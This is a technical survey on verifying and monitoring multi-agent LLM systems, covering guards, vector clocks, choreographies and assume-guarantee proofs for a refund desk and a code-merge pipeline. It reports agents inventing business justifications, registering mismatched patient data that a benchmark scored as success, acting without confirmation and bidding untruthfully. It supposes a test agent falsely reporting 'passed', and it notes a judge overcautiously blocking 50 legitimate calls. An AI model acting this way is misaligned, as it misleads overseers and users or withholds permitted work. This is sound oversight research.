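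### Rules that nobody wrote

These checks are less effective at finding a missing rule. A missing rule has no formula to translate back, and the existing rules may be satisfiable, consistent and correct. If the shop adds a tool for store credit and nobody writes a rule for it, every check on the refund rules still passes.

Situations that no contract covers may matter more than mistranslation. When Xiao and colleagues applied their contracts to recorded runs, almost all the unsafe runs they missed involved such situations.

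Test traces help if they are written from the policy instead of the formulas, but they can miss the same requirements the formulas miss. Anand and colleagues found an example in SOP-Bench, a benchmark of workplace procedures. To register a patient, an agent has to look up details such as insurance status and pass them to the registration tool. The benchmark's version of that tool ignores what the agent enters and always returns the correct stored answer, and the scorer checks only the tool's output. In 68% of the runs by unguarded Qwen3 agents that the benchmark counted as successful, the agent had registered a patient with details that didn't match the lookups. A developer who tested a rule library against this scorer would never learn that the library needed a rule about those details.

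An operator can check the list of tools for any that no rule mentions. It is safer to refuse every call that no rule explicitly permits, as LEANGUARD does, because a forgotten tool then causes a customer complaint instead of a loss. But this doesn't help if a rule permits the call and leaves out a condition it needs. Dantas and colleagues list collecting rules at scale as an open problem and call attempts to extract them automatically from regulations or demonstrations "nascent".

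### Values that a trace doesn't contain

The shop can write down only parts of "Do not manipulate the user." After a customer declines store credit, the agent must not offer it again: G(decline → G ¬offer). The agent must not say that an offer ends today if the database gives a later date. Both rules are useful, and a monitor can check them if the messages are labelled correctly.

But an agent can follow both and still manipulate people. Suppose it tells a customer, "A refund takes ten days, but store credit is instant." The agent may be giving helpful information, or it may have noticed that the customer is short of money and be using the delay to push them into a worse deal. If the messages and tool calls are the same in both cases, the traces are the same, and every formula gives them the same verdict, whatever temporal operators it uses.

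The shop could record more, such as whether customers say afterwards that they felt pressured, and test whether the agent's wording changes when a customer mentions money problems. These measures would catch some cases, but someone would still have to decide how much pressure is too much, and reasonable people disagree about that. The shop could instead use a language model to label when the proposition *manipulative* is true, and enforce G ¬manipulative. The formula would then add almost nothing, because the result would depend entirely on the model's labels.

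People writing a formula are often tempted to replace such a value with something easier to observe. In one of MENTOR's travel tasks, the policy allows business class on short flights only for an urgent business need. Unguarded agents often invented one. A rule that only requires some text in the "urgent reason" field would accept an invented reason. MENTOR requires the user to have stated the reason, which stops the agent from making one up, though the user still can.

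### Why write formulas at all?

Methods that don't use formulas also get policies wrong, and their mistakes are harder to find and fix. Dantas and colleagues discuss Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow principles written in ordinary language. The principles may conflict, and nobody can prove that the model complies with any of them.

Language models that judge each call have a similar problem. In Anand and colleagues' experiments, a judge called DynaGuard blocked 50 calls in a row during a flight-booking task because the agent had not asked the user for confirmation. The manual requires confirmation only for certain actions, and some of the blocked calls just looked up information. In another task, the judge blocked a forbidden business-class request in 12 runs and allowed it in 2. An operator could reword the judge's instructions, but no single line produced the error.

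A wrong formula is wrong in the same way every time, so an attacker who finds the gap can use it repeatedly, but the shop can find it too. MENTOR stores each rule with the sentence of the manual it came from and can show the agent that sentence when it blocks a call, so anyone who disagrees can point to the sentence, the formula or the difference between them. With the gift-card rule, a reviewer can see that the formula looks for the text "gift_card" but doesn't check who owns the card. A programmer can add that condition, test it on a few runs, and then apply the new rule to old logs to find which refunds went to strangers' cards.

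## What can be checked when no agent sees the whole system?

So far, each rule applied to a single numbered list of events. When agents run on different machines and exchange messages, there is no such list, because each agent records only what it did and received. If the policy-checking agent revokes an approval at about the same moment as the payments agent issues the refund, the two records may not show which happened first. Timestamps help only if the machines' clocks agree. Messages also take time to arrive, so even with perfect timestamps, the payments agent could issue the refund before receiving a revocation that had already been sent.

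### Causal order and vector clocks

Lamport, in *Time, Clocks and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978), used an order based on what could have affected what. An event comes before another in this causal order if:

- the same agent did both, and did the first one earlier,
- the first is the sending of a message and the second is its receipt, or
- a chain of such links leads from the first to the second.

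If no chain connects two events in either direction, they are concurrent, and neither could have influenced the other. Lamport got the idea from special relativity, in which observers can disagree about which of two events happened first.

A message sequence chart is a drawing of this order. Each agent has a vertical line with its events from top to bottom, and each message is an arrow from one line to another. An event comes before another if you can get from the first to the second by moving down the lines and along the arrows.

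Programs track the same order with vector clocks. A vector clock is a list of numbers, one per agent, that counts how many of each agent's events lie in the causal past. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) gives the textbook rules. An agent adds 1 to its own number at every event and attaches its clock to every message it sends. When it receives a message, it also keeps the larger of its own number and the message's number for each of the other agents.

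The table applies these rules to a team of coding agents. A TestRunner tests a patch, an Orchestrator proposes merging it into the main code, and a Committer decides whether to merge.

| Event | Clock (TestRunner, Orchestrator, Committer) |
| --- | --- |
| The required tests pass | (1, 0, 0) |
| TestRunner sends "passed" to Committer | (2, 0, 0) |
| Committer receives "passed" | (2, 0, 1) |
| A later test fails | (3, 0, 0) |
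| TestRunner sends "failed" to Committer | (4, 0, 0) |
| Orchestrator sends the merge proposal | (0, 1, 0) |
| Committer receives the proposal | (2, 1, 2) |
| Committer decides | (2, 1, 3) |

The proposal arrives with clock (0, 1, 0) when the Committer's clock is (2, 0, 1). The Committer keeps the larger number in each position, which gives (2, 1, 1), then adds one to its own position for the receipt, which gives (2, 1, 2).

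One event comes before another exactly when no number in its clock is larger than the corresponding number in the other clock. The failed test has the clock (3, 0, 0) and the decision has (2, 1, 3). The first number is larger for the failed test and the second is larger for the decision, so the two events are concurrent, and their order in the table is arbitrary. When the Committer made its decision, it had seen only two of the TestRunner's events, and the "failed" message was still in transit.

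### A guard for merging a patch

Bollig (2026) builds a logic on this order in *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows*. The logic's formulas are guards that determine which branch a workflow takes. If the guard on a merge is false, the Committer can reject the patch, ask for another test run or call in a person.

The logic has the past-time operators "previous" and "since", which refer back to one agent's own events. It adds an operator written @. The formula @A(φ) is true if φ is true at the latest event of agent A in the causal past, and @A.x is the value of the variable x at that event. If the causal past contains no event of A, any condition that depends on one is false.

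Bollig's example also has a Security agent that scans the patch. The Committer may merge if all four parts of this guard are true:

- @TestRunner.candidate = candidate
- @Security.candidate = candidate
- @TestRunner(status ≠ failed S status = passed)
- @Security(status ≠ critical S status = cleared)

The first two parts require that both reviewers' latest visible results are about the patch in the proposal. The third requires that the tests have passed and that the TestRunner has recorded no failure since, as far as the Committer can see. The fourth sets the same requirement for the security scan.

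The guard refers to the TestRunner's own history because reports can arrive out of order. Suppose the "passed" report goes through another agent and arrives after "failed". A rule that checks only the last report received would then allow the merge. Bollig's guard would block it, since the clocks show that "failed" is newer.

The guard depends on agents setting their variables correctly. The TestRunner resets *status* when it starts on a new patch. If the reset changed *status* from "passed" to "running", the third part of the guard would stay true because of the previous patch, while *candidate* would already name the new one. If the Committer then received any message from the TestRunner, it could merge an untested patch. A reset that deletes the value avoids this, because Bollig's logic treats comparisons with missing values as false.

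### How the monitor keeps up

No agent has the whole chart, so each one keeps a small summary of it. The summary contains the agent's vector clock, the latest visible values of the variables in the guards, and the truth value of every part of every guard at each agent's latest visible event. The agent attaches a copy to each message it sends.

When the Committer receives a message, its monitor goes through these steps:

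1. For each agent, it compares the number in the message's clock with its own. If the message's number is larger, it copies the message's entries for that agent.
2. It merges the clocks and adds 1 for the receipt.
3. It updates its own variables and works out the truth value of every formula, starting with the smallest parts.

News can therefore reach the Committer through a third agent. Suppose the TestRunner had also told the Orchestrator about the failure before the merge proposal went out. The proposal would then have carried the newer entries, and the guard would have blocked the merge even while the TestRunner's direct message was still in transit. When that older message arrived, the Committer would have copied nothing from it.

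Bollig proves that the value the monitor computes for a formula always matches the formula's truth value on the message sequence chart. The main step in the proof covers what happens when the Committer receives a message. The Committer and the sender have each seen the TestRunner's events up to some point. Together they have seen everything up to the later point, so keeping the larger number is correct.

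The proof assistant Lean 4 checks the definitions of charts and formulas, the evaluation of formulas, the update on receipt, and the correctness theorem, with no gaps or extra axioms. AI coding agents helped write the Lean code, but this matters little because Lean checks every step, whoever wrote it. People still have to read the definitions to see whether they describe the right thing. Unlike LEANGUARD, the working monitor is a separate Python program that Lean hasn't checked, so it could contain mistakes.

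The monitor has little overhead. In the code-review example, it takes about 0.05 to 0.07 milliseconds per event, which is negligible next to a call to a language model, and adds about 1.2 KB to each message. With 32 agents, the added data grows to 17.0 KB per message because the summary has entries for every agent.

### A correct monitor and a faulty patch

When the Committer makes its decision in the table, the latest TestRunner event visible to it is the second, which has the status "passed". If the security scan has cleared the same patch, all four parts of the guard are true, and the Committer merges a patch that has already failed a test.

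The monitor correctly computed what the Committer could know, and no algorithm could have detected the failure from the messages that had arrived. Bollig uses this case to clarify that the guard allows a merge once the required tests have passed, unless a later failure is visible. This policy is weaker than merging only after all the tests have finished.

The stronger policy requires the Committer to wait for a message that all the tests are done. This would have caught the failure. But every merge then takes as long as the slowest test, and if the TestRunner crashes, nothing gets merged. A time limit would keep merges moving, but someone would have to decide what happens when it runs out.

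A lower-overhead option is for the Committer to ask the TestRunner for its current verdict and wait for the reply. In the example, this would reveal the failure and require only one round trip. But another test could fail just after the TestRunner replies. The TestRunner could delay further tests until the merge is complete, but that wouldn't fix any defects in the patch.

More acknowledgements don't solve the problem in general. In a classic puzzle, two generals must attack at the same time or not at all, and their messengers may get lost. Halpern and Moses prove in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment* that under any correct protocol, the generals attack only if the attack is common knowledge, meaning that both know of it, both know that both know, and so on without end. *Common knowledge revisited* explains that messages cannot create common knowledge if their delivery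 isn't guaranteed. *Explicit Evidence Systems with Common Knowledge* (2010) reaches the same conclusion for any number of messages and acknowledgements.

This would matter if one agent had to merge a patch at exactly the moment another deployed it. The Committer can still merge safely on its own if it merges only after receiving the final test report, because a lost message could then only prevent a good merge.

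A **central log** would put all events in a single order, and a monitor reading a log sorted by sending time would see the failure before the decision. But the failure report also takes time to reach the log. To prevent bad merges, the server that keeps the log must also control merging, by processing reports and merge requests one at a time and refusing a merge once it has received a failure report. Every agent then depends on that server being fast and available, and a failure report can't block a merge until it reaches the server. Without this control, the log still lets someone find a bad merge later and reverse it.

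### What does fresh information cost?

Agents that share a database can also act on outdated information. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) gives the example of a flight-booking agent that reads a trip date of 14 June and spends several seconds drafting the reservation. Meanwhile, the user changes the date to 21 June through another agent. The first agent then books the flight for 14 June, although no part of the system has failed.

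In Khan's tests with GPT-4o, this kind of error occurred in 1%, 35% and 100% of sessions on three workloads. Khan designed two of the workloads to produce the low and high extremes, so these figures don't show how common the error is in practice.

One remedy is locking, which stops other agents from changing the data while one agent is working with it. Locking multiplied costs by up to 1.6 with GPT-4o and 2.3 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Another remedy is to let all the agents work and have each one check just before saving whether the data has changed. If it has, the agent discards its draft and starts again. Khan found this much cheaper, with about 8% more tokens on one workload and no clear difference on the others.

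The second method would suit the merge example if the code repository stored the test status. The repository would check for a change and merge in a single operation, as the payment service has to do with approvals. An agent can redo a discarded draft, but it can't take back a payment or an email, so the check has to come before any irreversible action.

### Deriving each agent's program from one workflow

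Programmers can avoid some coordination failures by writing the whole interaction as a single global workflow, an approach called choreographic programming. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) takes this approach in ZipperGen, the framework that Causal Past Logic extends. ZipperGen derives a local program for each agent from the workflow, a step called projection.

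The table shows a projection for a simple version of the refund desk.

| Global workflow | Front-desk agent | Policy-checking agent | Payments agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Front desk passes on a request | send request | receive request | – |
| Policy checker decides | – | decide | – |
| *Added: policy checker announces the decision* | receive decision | send decision to both | receive decision |
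| If yes: policy checker sends the approval | – | send approval | receive approval |
| If yes: payments agent pays and reports | receive report | – | pay, send report |
| If no: policy checker sends a refusal | receive refusal | send refusal | – |
| Front desk writes to the customer | write | – | – |

ZipperGen, rather than the programmer, adds the third row to announce which branch the workflow has taken. Otherwise, only the policy-checking agent would have that information, and the payments agent would wait forever for an approval after every refusal.

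Agents are deadlocked when they wait for each other in a circle, or for a message that nobody will send. Language models don't reliably avoid this by talking. In *DPBench* (2026), agents competed for shared resources, and exchanging one round of messages before committing to an action didn't significantly reduce deadlocks over 30 trials. A classical remedy is for all agents to pick up resources in the same fixed order.

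Bollig and colleagues prove two results about projection, both checked in Lean 4. The local programs together produce exactly the runs that the global workflow describes, apart from the added announcements. The programs also cannot deadlock, because every unfinished run can still reach a proper end. The difficulty is that one agent may have started the next part of the workflow while another is still in the previous part. The proof shows that the slower agents can always finish the earlier part in a way that fits what the faster ones have already done.

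*Mech* (2026) and *A Principled Approach to Concurrency, Nondeterminism, and Asynchrony in Choreographies* (2026) also derive deadlock-freedom from correct projection. Their definition of deadlock-freedom is weaker in one respect, since it requires only that an unfinished system can always take another step, so two agents that send each other thank-you messages forever would satisfy it.

Projection also preserves the order of events. In the refund workflow, the payments agent never pays before it has received an approval. This is guaranteed in every possible run, whatever the language models write, because the models only fill in values such as the decision, while ZipperGen's own code sends the messages and starts each action.

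But the guarantee has limits:

- It assumes that every loop ends and every model call returns. If the policy-checking agent's model never answers, the other two agents wait for it, and the theorem is still true. Bollig and colleagues leave timeouts to future work.
- It treats each action as a closed box. If "pay" is a language model with its own tools, the theorem doesn't restrict what it does with them.
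- It covers only the messages in the workflow. This version of the refund desk has no revocations. If the programmer adds them as messages, a revocation can be in transit when the payments agent pays, just like the failed test.

### Protocols for agents that already exist

Projection produces new programs, but a team may want to connect agents it already has. Multiparty session types were designed for this. *A Synthetic Reconstruction of Multiparty Session Types (with Appendix)* (2025) describes the classical method. A programmer writes a global type that lists who sends what kind of message to whom and in what order. Projection then turns the global type into a local type for each participant, and a type checker compares each participant's code with its local type before the code runs.

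A type checker can't do this with a language model, because no code determines what the model will send. The protocol has to restrict the model while it runs. *Strabo* (2026) describes an adapter that lists the actions the protocol currently allows an agent and enforces the required order. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) offers the model only the tools allowed at the current stage. At an airline's service desk, for example, the tools that change a booking become available only after the customer has said "yes".

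Sikaroudi tested this with simulated customers who at first refused to confirm and told the agent to "just do it". An ordinary agent made changes without a "yes" in 29 of 128 runs with Claude Haiku 5.5 and in 13 of 50 with GPT-4.1. The Concordat agent never did, which is unsurprising because its gate and the scoring used the same test for a "yes". That test looks for a keyword, so "yes, but not that one" would also unlock the tools. Task success did not differ significantly between the two agents.

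### Correct messages with false contents

A message can arrive in the right order, with the right type, and still be false. A session type can require the policy-checking agent to send an order number and an amount, but any values of the right types satisfy it, including ones the model made up.

An experiment by Bollig and colleagues shows that agents can coordinate correctly and still produce a wrong result. They asked language models to write ZipperGen workflows that divided an arithmetic problem among three calculator agents. If the problem involved division by zero, the whole answer was supposed to be 0. ZipperGen accepted and ran 28 workflows from three models, and the deadlock theorem covered all of them. Six still returned −10 because they applied the rule only to the division, not to the whole answer.

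Agents may also have reasons to send false information. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) ran auctions in which bidders do best by bidding what the item is worth to them. One model bid its exact value in all 30 trials. Another did so in only one, although its other bids were close. A program can check that a bid is a number and comes at the right time, but it can't check whether the bid is truthful, because the message doesn't include the bidder's true value.

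In *Pact*, Gopinathan, Feser and colleagues (2026) point out that choreographies assume that participants cooperate and give no reason why an agent would follow the protocol. Their language adds each participant's choices and interests, which turns a protocol into a game that a program can analyse. In their example, a buyer who takes a high price as a sign of quality gives the seller a reason to charge high prices for bad books. The work is at an early stage, and its predictions depend on whether the protocol's designers describe the participants' interests correctly.

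The Committer's guard also relies on what other agents report. If the TestRunner is a language model that sets its status to "passed" without running the tests, the monitor forwards that value correctly, and the guard allows the merge. Setting the status directly from the test program's output would be safer, although the tests may miss the fault.

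## When do proofs about separate agents add up to a proof about the whole?

The merge guard protects the code only if the TestRunner reports its results truthfully, and the payments agent is safe only if approvals are given carefully. A proof about either team has to account for how its agents affect each other. A verifier can examine all the agents together, or examine each one under stated assumptions about the others and then combine the results.

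### Why not check all the agents together?

A joint state records what every agent is doing at one moment. If each of n agents has k possible states, there can be up to kⁿ joint states. If each of the three refund agents has 1,000 states in the model, a model checker may have to search a billion joint states, and adding a fourth such agent could raise that to a trillion. *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning* (Namjoshi and Trefler, 2000) calls this state explosion one of the main obstacles to wider use of model checking.

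In the August 2026 version of their survey, Dantas and colleagues report that, for the branching-time logics they discuss, checking a single agent takes polynomial time in the size of its model, but checking several composed agents is PSPACE-complete. Every known algorithm for PSPACE-complete problems takes exponential time in the worst case.

It is harder still to check whether the front-desk and payments agents could together force a refund whatever the policy-checking agent does. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) can express this question. If every agent sees the full state, checking an ATL formula takes polynomial time in the size of the joint model, but that model may already be exponentially large. Checking a formula in ATL*, a more expressive version, takes doubly exponential time. If the agents see only part of the state and remember everything they have seen, even ATL becomes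 undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer every case. Dantas and colleagues consider this the realistic case, because language-model agents don't see each other's reasoning.

This doesn't rule out proofs about the refund desk. "No refund before an approval" is about what happens in every run, not what a group of agents could force, and an algorithm can always check whether it holds for a finite model, given enough time. Even for questions about groups, *Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability* (2023) gives a rule for splitting the proof by agent. The rule never proves a false claim, but it cannot prove every true one.

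Both multi-agent verification studies in the survey reduce the system to a single automaton. One assigns tasks to factory robots and checks LTL rules on the composed automaton. The other, AgentVerify, treats the language model as a source of arbitrary choices inside a finite-state machine. According to Dantas and colleagues, neither study models the agents as separate processes running at the same time.

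### A guarantee for the refund desk, line by line

Assume-guarantee reasoning avoids building the joint model. Its basic statement is a triple, ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩, which *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) defines as follows: any system that contains the component M and satisfies the assumption A also satisfies the property P. The simplest rule combines two triples:

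- ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩: with M₁ in it, a system that satisfies A also satisfies P.
- ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩: M₂ ensures A without any assumption.
- Therefore, ⟨true⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨P⟩: M₁ and M₂ running together ensure P.

Suppose the shop wants to prove that no refund goes out before someone has looked up the order. The proposition *lookup* means that the policy-checking agent looks up the order, and *arrive* means that an approval reaches the payments agent. For a single order, the proof is:

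| Line | Statement | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The payments agent pays only after an approval has arrived: G(refund → O arrive). | Promise of the payments agent |
| 2 | The policy-checking agent sends an approval only after a lookup. | Promise of the policy-checking agent |
| 3 | The other two agents never send approvals. | Promises of the front-desk and payments agents |
| 4 | The message system delivers only messages that an agent has sent. | Property of the message system |
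| 5 | An approval arrives only after a lookup: G(arrive → O lookup). | Lines 2, 3 and 4 |
| 6 | No refund goes out without an earlier lookup: G(refund → O lookup). | Lines 1 and 5 |

Line 6 follows from lines 1 and 5. If a step has a refund, an approval arrived at that step or earlier (line 1), and a lookup came before the approval (line 5). Line 5 serves as A in the rule, the condition that the payments agent needs everything around it to meet.

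Each promise is about one agent, so a model checker can test it on a model of that agent and a small automaton for the assumption. For three agents with 1,000 states each, this takes three searches of perhaps a few thousand states each instead of one search of up to a billion.

The proof also shows what a change to the system affects. Suppose the shop lets the front-desk agent forward approvals on busy days. Line 3 is now false, so line 5 no longer follows, even though the payments and policy-checking agents are the same as before. The shop has to prove that the front-desk agent forwards only genuine approvals.

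*Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) gives a short proof that the basic rule is sound for communicating programs. Suppose both premises hold but some joint run violates P. M₂ can perform its part of that run, so A allows it. M₁ can then violate P in an environment that satisfies A, which contradicts the first premise. The rule is also complete, because M₂ itself can serve as the assumption. With that choice, however, checking the first premise means examining M₁ and M₂ together, so the rule saves work only if a much simpler assumption is enough.

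### Can two agents rely on each other?

In the proof above, the payments agent relies on the policy-checking agent, but not the other way round. In many systems, the agents depend on each other. *Composing Specifications*, by Abadi and Lamport, explains that this makes their proofs difficult to combine, because each component is required to behave correctly only when its environment does, and the components are part of each other's environments.

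The following example adapts one from *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995). Suppose the policy-checking and payments agents each store a copy of the refund limit, which starts at 50 dollars. To keep the copies the same, each agent repeatedly replaces its copy with the other's. Each agent is guaranteed to keep its copy at 50 as long as the other's stays at 50. Can the shop conclude that both copies will always stay at 50?

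The answer depends on what "as long as" means. In ordinary contract theory, and in Xiao and colleagues' definition for ContrAgent, a component satisfies its contract if each of its behaviours either meets the guarantee or breaks the assumption. A run in which both copies jump to 5,000 at step 8 would therefore satisfy both contracts, because each contract requires something only if the other copy always stays at 50, and neither does. Abadi and Lamport point out a related flaw, that a component can break its guarantee first and still satisfy its contract if the environment breaks the assumption later.

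The remedy goes back to *Proofs of Networks of Processes* (Misra and Chandy, 1981), which specified each process by a pair of assertions. *Assumption/Guarantee Specifications in Linear-Time Temporal Logic* (Jonsson and Tsay) explains that if the assumption has held up to the previous step, the guarantee must hold up to the current one. At the first step, the guarantee must hold without any assumption.

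Let p mean that the policy-checking agent's copy is 50, and q that the payments agent's copy is 50. In the notation of Namjoshi and Trefler, the two contracts are ¬(q U ¬p) and ¬(p U ¬q). The first says that p never fails at a step if q has held at every earlier step, and the second says the same with p and q exchanged. Induction now gives the result:

1. At the first step there are no earlier steps, so the contracts require both p and q.
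2. Suppose both have held at every step up to step i. The first contract then requires p at step i + 1, and the second requires q.
3. So both hold at every step.

If a copy ever changed, there would be a first change. Whichever agent made it would break its contract, because the other agent's copy had been correct up to that point. *Proving safety and liveness of communicating processes with examples* (Misra, Chandy and Smith, 1982) uses a similar induction on the number of messages instead of steps.

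This argument works for safety properties but not for liveness properties. Suppose the payments agent pays only after the policy-checking agent sends a final confirmation, and the policy-checking agent sends that confirmation only after it receives proof of payment. The payments agent can guarantee that it will eventually pay if the confirmation comes, and the policy-checking agent can guarantee that it will eventually confirm if the payment comes. Both guarantees hold, but the two agents wait for each other forever and the customer never gets the money.

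Induction needs a first moment at which something goes wrong, and here there is none, because at every step both agents could still act later. Abadi and Lamport call such failures "sins of omission". In their example, two processes copy each other's variable, and both variables start at 0. The circular argument correctly shows that both stay at 0. Applied to liveness, the same argument would lead to the false conclusion that both eventually become 1.

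One repair is to give one agent a duty that doesn't depend on the other agent. If the policy-checking agent has to confirm every valid request without waiting for proof of payment, the dependence is no longer circular. For liveness, Misra and colleagues use techniques similar to those for proving that a program terminates. Such proofs typically find a quantity that keeps falling and cannot fall forever, such as the number of tasks left.

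Another repair is to give each agent a deadline. "Neither agent has missed its ten-step deadline" is a safety property, so the circular rule applies again, but the waiting agents now fail their individual checks. The payments agent breaks its contract by missing its deadline at step 10 when the policy-checking agent has missed none up to step 9, so the verifier detects the deadlock.

Later rules can handle some liveness properties without deadlines. According to *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* (2015), Stark proposed a rule for liveness promises that don't depend on each other in a circle, and McMillan proposed one for circular reasoning. Namjoshi and Trefler's version of McMillan's rule ranks the promises, and a promise can rely on lower-ranked ones at the same moment but on others only at earlier moments.

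### Can circular rules prove everything that is true?

Namjoshi and Trefler found that several sound circular rules are incomplete, meaning that they cannot prove some true properties. In one of their examples, two programs pass four tokens around in a circle, like two jugglers whose four hands are always full. A rule based on McMillan's work cannot prove the true claim that both left hands are always full, because the first juggler's left hand receives whatever was in the second juggler's right hand, and the claim is only about left hands.

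The proof works once it also claims that the right hands are always full. Namjoshi and Trefler's own rule allows such helper claims, and they prove that it is sound and complete for LTL. In the 2010 journal version, they show that the helper claims need to mention only the interface between the components. This is encouraging for language-model agents, because people can write claims about messages and shared data, but not about what happens inside the model.

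A theorem in Maier's *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete* seems to contradict this result. Both theorems can be correct only if they cover different classes of rules. The difference may not matter much for verifying a particular system, because Namjoshi and Trefler also show how to turn a circular proof into a non-circular one and back. Going from circular to non-circular at most roughly doubles the exponent in their bound on the computation needed for checking.

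### Finding the assumption automatically

The hard part is often finding an assumption strong enough to prove one agent safe but weak enough for the others to satisfy. Cobleigh, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu (2003) automated this step in *Learning Assumptions for Compositional Verification*. Their method generates an assumption for one component and checks it against the rest of the system. If a check fails, the method uses the counterexample to revise the assumption.

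For the payments agent and the rule "no refund without an earlier lookup", the search might go like this:

| Round | Proposed assumption | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Approvals can arrive at any time. | An approval arrives without a lookup, and the payments agent pays. The assumption is too weak. |
| 2 | Approvals never arrive. | The payments agent is safe, but the policy-checking agent does send approvals after lookups. The payments agent handles these correctly, so the assumption is too strict. |
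| 3 | Approvals arrive only after a lookup. | Both checks succeed. |

If the policy-checking agent in round 2 had sent an approval without a lookup, replaying that run would have shown the payments agent issuing a forbidden refund. The program would then have reported a real violation instead of changing the assumption.

Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues (2008) extended the method to start each assumption with only a few kinds of events and add others when needed. In their case studies, they found that learning assumptions can scale significantly better than checking the whole system.

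But the method requires knowing what a component can do after a given sequence of events. A program can calculate this for a finite model, but a tester can only run the sequence on a language model and observe the response, which may differ on the next run. The learned assumption could therefore be wrong because the tester never saw a response that violates it.

### Two safe agents with a forbidden ability

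*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a small example of how separate checks can fail. Suppose the front-desk agent can change a customer's registered bank account (u₁), and the payments agent can send a refund to the registered account (u₂). The forbidden capability, f, is sending the shop's money to an account of one's choice. The only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together give f.

To find everything a team can do, a program starts with the team's capabilities and keeps applying the rules until nothing new appears.

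| Team | Starts with | Ends with | Safe? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Front-desk agent alone | u₁ | u₁ | yes |
| Payments agent alone | u₂ | u₂ | yes |
| Both agents | u₁, u₂ | u₁, u₂, f | no |

This cannot happen if every rule needs only one capability, because the pair could then reach only what at least one of the agents could reach alone.

Spera works at Minerva CQ, and a provisional patent covers the paper's methods, so there is a commercial interest in the result. The paper acknowledges that the mathematics is not new and that security researchers have studied such combinations of privileges for decades.

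Some of the paper's other theorems are wrong. One is that capabilities have diminishing returns, so that adding a capability to a larger set never gains more than adding it to a smaller one. But adding u₂ to an empty set gains one capability, and adding it to u₁ gains two. Another is that deciding whether a set is minimally unsafe (unsafe, but safe if any one member is removed) is coNP-complete. A program can check this quickly by removing one capability at a time, so the theorem could be true only if P = NP. Neither mistake affects the three-capability example.

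Spera also looked for joint dependencies in 900 recorded runs from two benchmarks of tool use. In 42.6% of the runs, at least one step needed several capabilities together (47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench). Results for two further benchmarks are pending. Joint dependencies are common, but most could be harmless, as when a travel agent needs both a price and a visa check before it books a flight. The 42.6% figure does not measure how often a combination is dangerous, or how often the capabilities belong to different agents.

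According to Spera, a system whose developers validate components individually and then combine them "has no formal guarantee of system-level safety". This is true if each check ignores the other agents, but not if the agents have contracts. The payments agent is safe only if the registered account really belongs to the customer who placed the order. Its contract must state this as an assumption, and another part of the system must guarantee it. The front-desk agent can't, because it can enter any account. The proof therefore fails at that assumption, which shows the shop what to fix. For example, the bank could confirm the account holder's name before a change takes effect.

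So the example doesn't contradict the assume-guarantee rule, because the combined system is unsafe and a sound rule can't prove that it is safe. Namjoshi and Trefler's completeness result counts against Spera's broad conclusion. It shows that if an LTL property is true of the combined system, separate checks with the right assumptions can prove it.

Spera proposes checking the combined set of capabilities, which takes little computation once someone has listed the rules. But if nobody has noticed that u₁ and u₂ together give f, the combined check passes too. Contracts have the same weakness, because someone has to realise that the payments agent depends on the account being correct.

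### Harmless skills that become harmful together

*Runaway Reaction* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) reported experiments in which this kind of failure occurred with publicly available software. An agent skill is a package of instructions, scripts and reference material for one kind of task. Public marketplaces offer many skills and mostly check the security of each one separately.

The researchers built a benchmark from 4,000 public skills and eight kinds of harmful behaviour. They ran pairs of skills in a sandbox and judged the result by its actual effects, not by what the agent said it had done. Some pairs of unmodified skills caused harmful behaviour even though both skills had passed a security check. Others did so only after the researchers adapted the skills, and each adapted skill still passed the check on its own.

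The experiments show that real skills can pass individual checks and still be harmful together. But each pair of skills was inside one agent, so the results don't show how often separate agents combine harmfully. The researchers also searched for harmful pairs, so the results don't show how often a user would install one by accident.

Zhou and colleagues also state a theorem that every skill in a safe combination must itself be safe, although safe skills can form an unsafe combination. The first half holds in their model because adding a skill only adds behaviour, but it doesn't hold for components that restrict each other. For example, a payments agent that might pay without approval is unsafe alone, but it can be safe behind a gate that refuses unapproved payments.

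### Who shows that an agent keeps its promise?

The assume-guarantee rule requires a proof of every promise. Software can often provide these proofs for ordinary code. *Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to propose contracts for a program's functions and a solver to check them. In the paper's example, a function reads four bytes from memory. The language model first proposes a contract that assumes the function receives a memory address that isn't empty. The solver finds an address with fewer than four readable bytes after it, so the model changes the assumption to require four readable bytes. The function passes the second check, and the solver can use the contract in place of the function's code when it checks the rest of the program.

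This works because the solver can examine the function's code. But a successful check covers only runs up to a chosen length, and it doesn't show that outside programs will satisfy the assumption when they call the function.

The components at the refund desk are language models, and no solver can examine their weights in this way. Some of their guarantees don't require that examination, because ordinary code around the models can enforce them.

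| Promise | How the shop can establish it | What could still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The payments agent pays only after an approval has arrived. | A gate in front of the refund tool | Money leaves through another tool |
| The policy-checking agent approves only after a lookup. | A gate in front of the approval tool | The agent ignores what it found |
| The other agents never send approvals. | The message system checks who sent each message | The front-desk agent talks the policy-checking agent into approving |
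| The policy-checking agent approves only refunds that the shop's policy allows. | Tests of the language model | The agent makes a mistake that the tests missed |

The first three promises are enough to prove that no refund goes out before a lookup, provided that the message system works and every refund goes through the gate. The proof holds whatever the three language models do, because it depends only on the gates and the message system.

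The shop could instead put one gate over all three agents, but that gate would need a reliable record of everything they do. With separate contracts, the payments gate only has to track which approvals have arrived, and it doesn't need access to the order database or the policy-checking agent's log.

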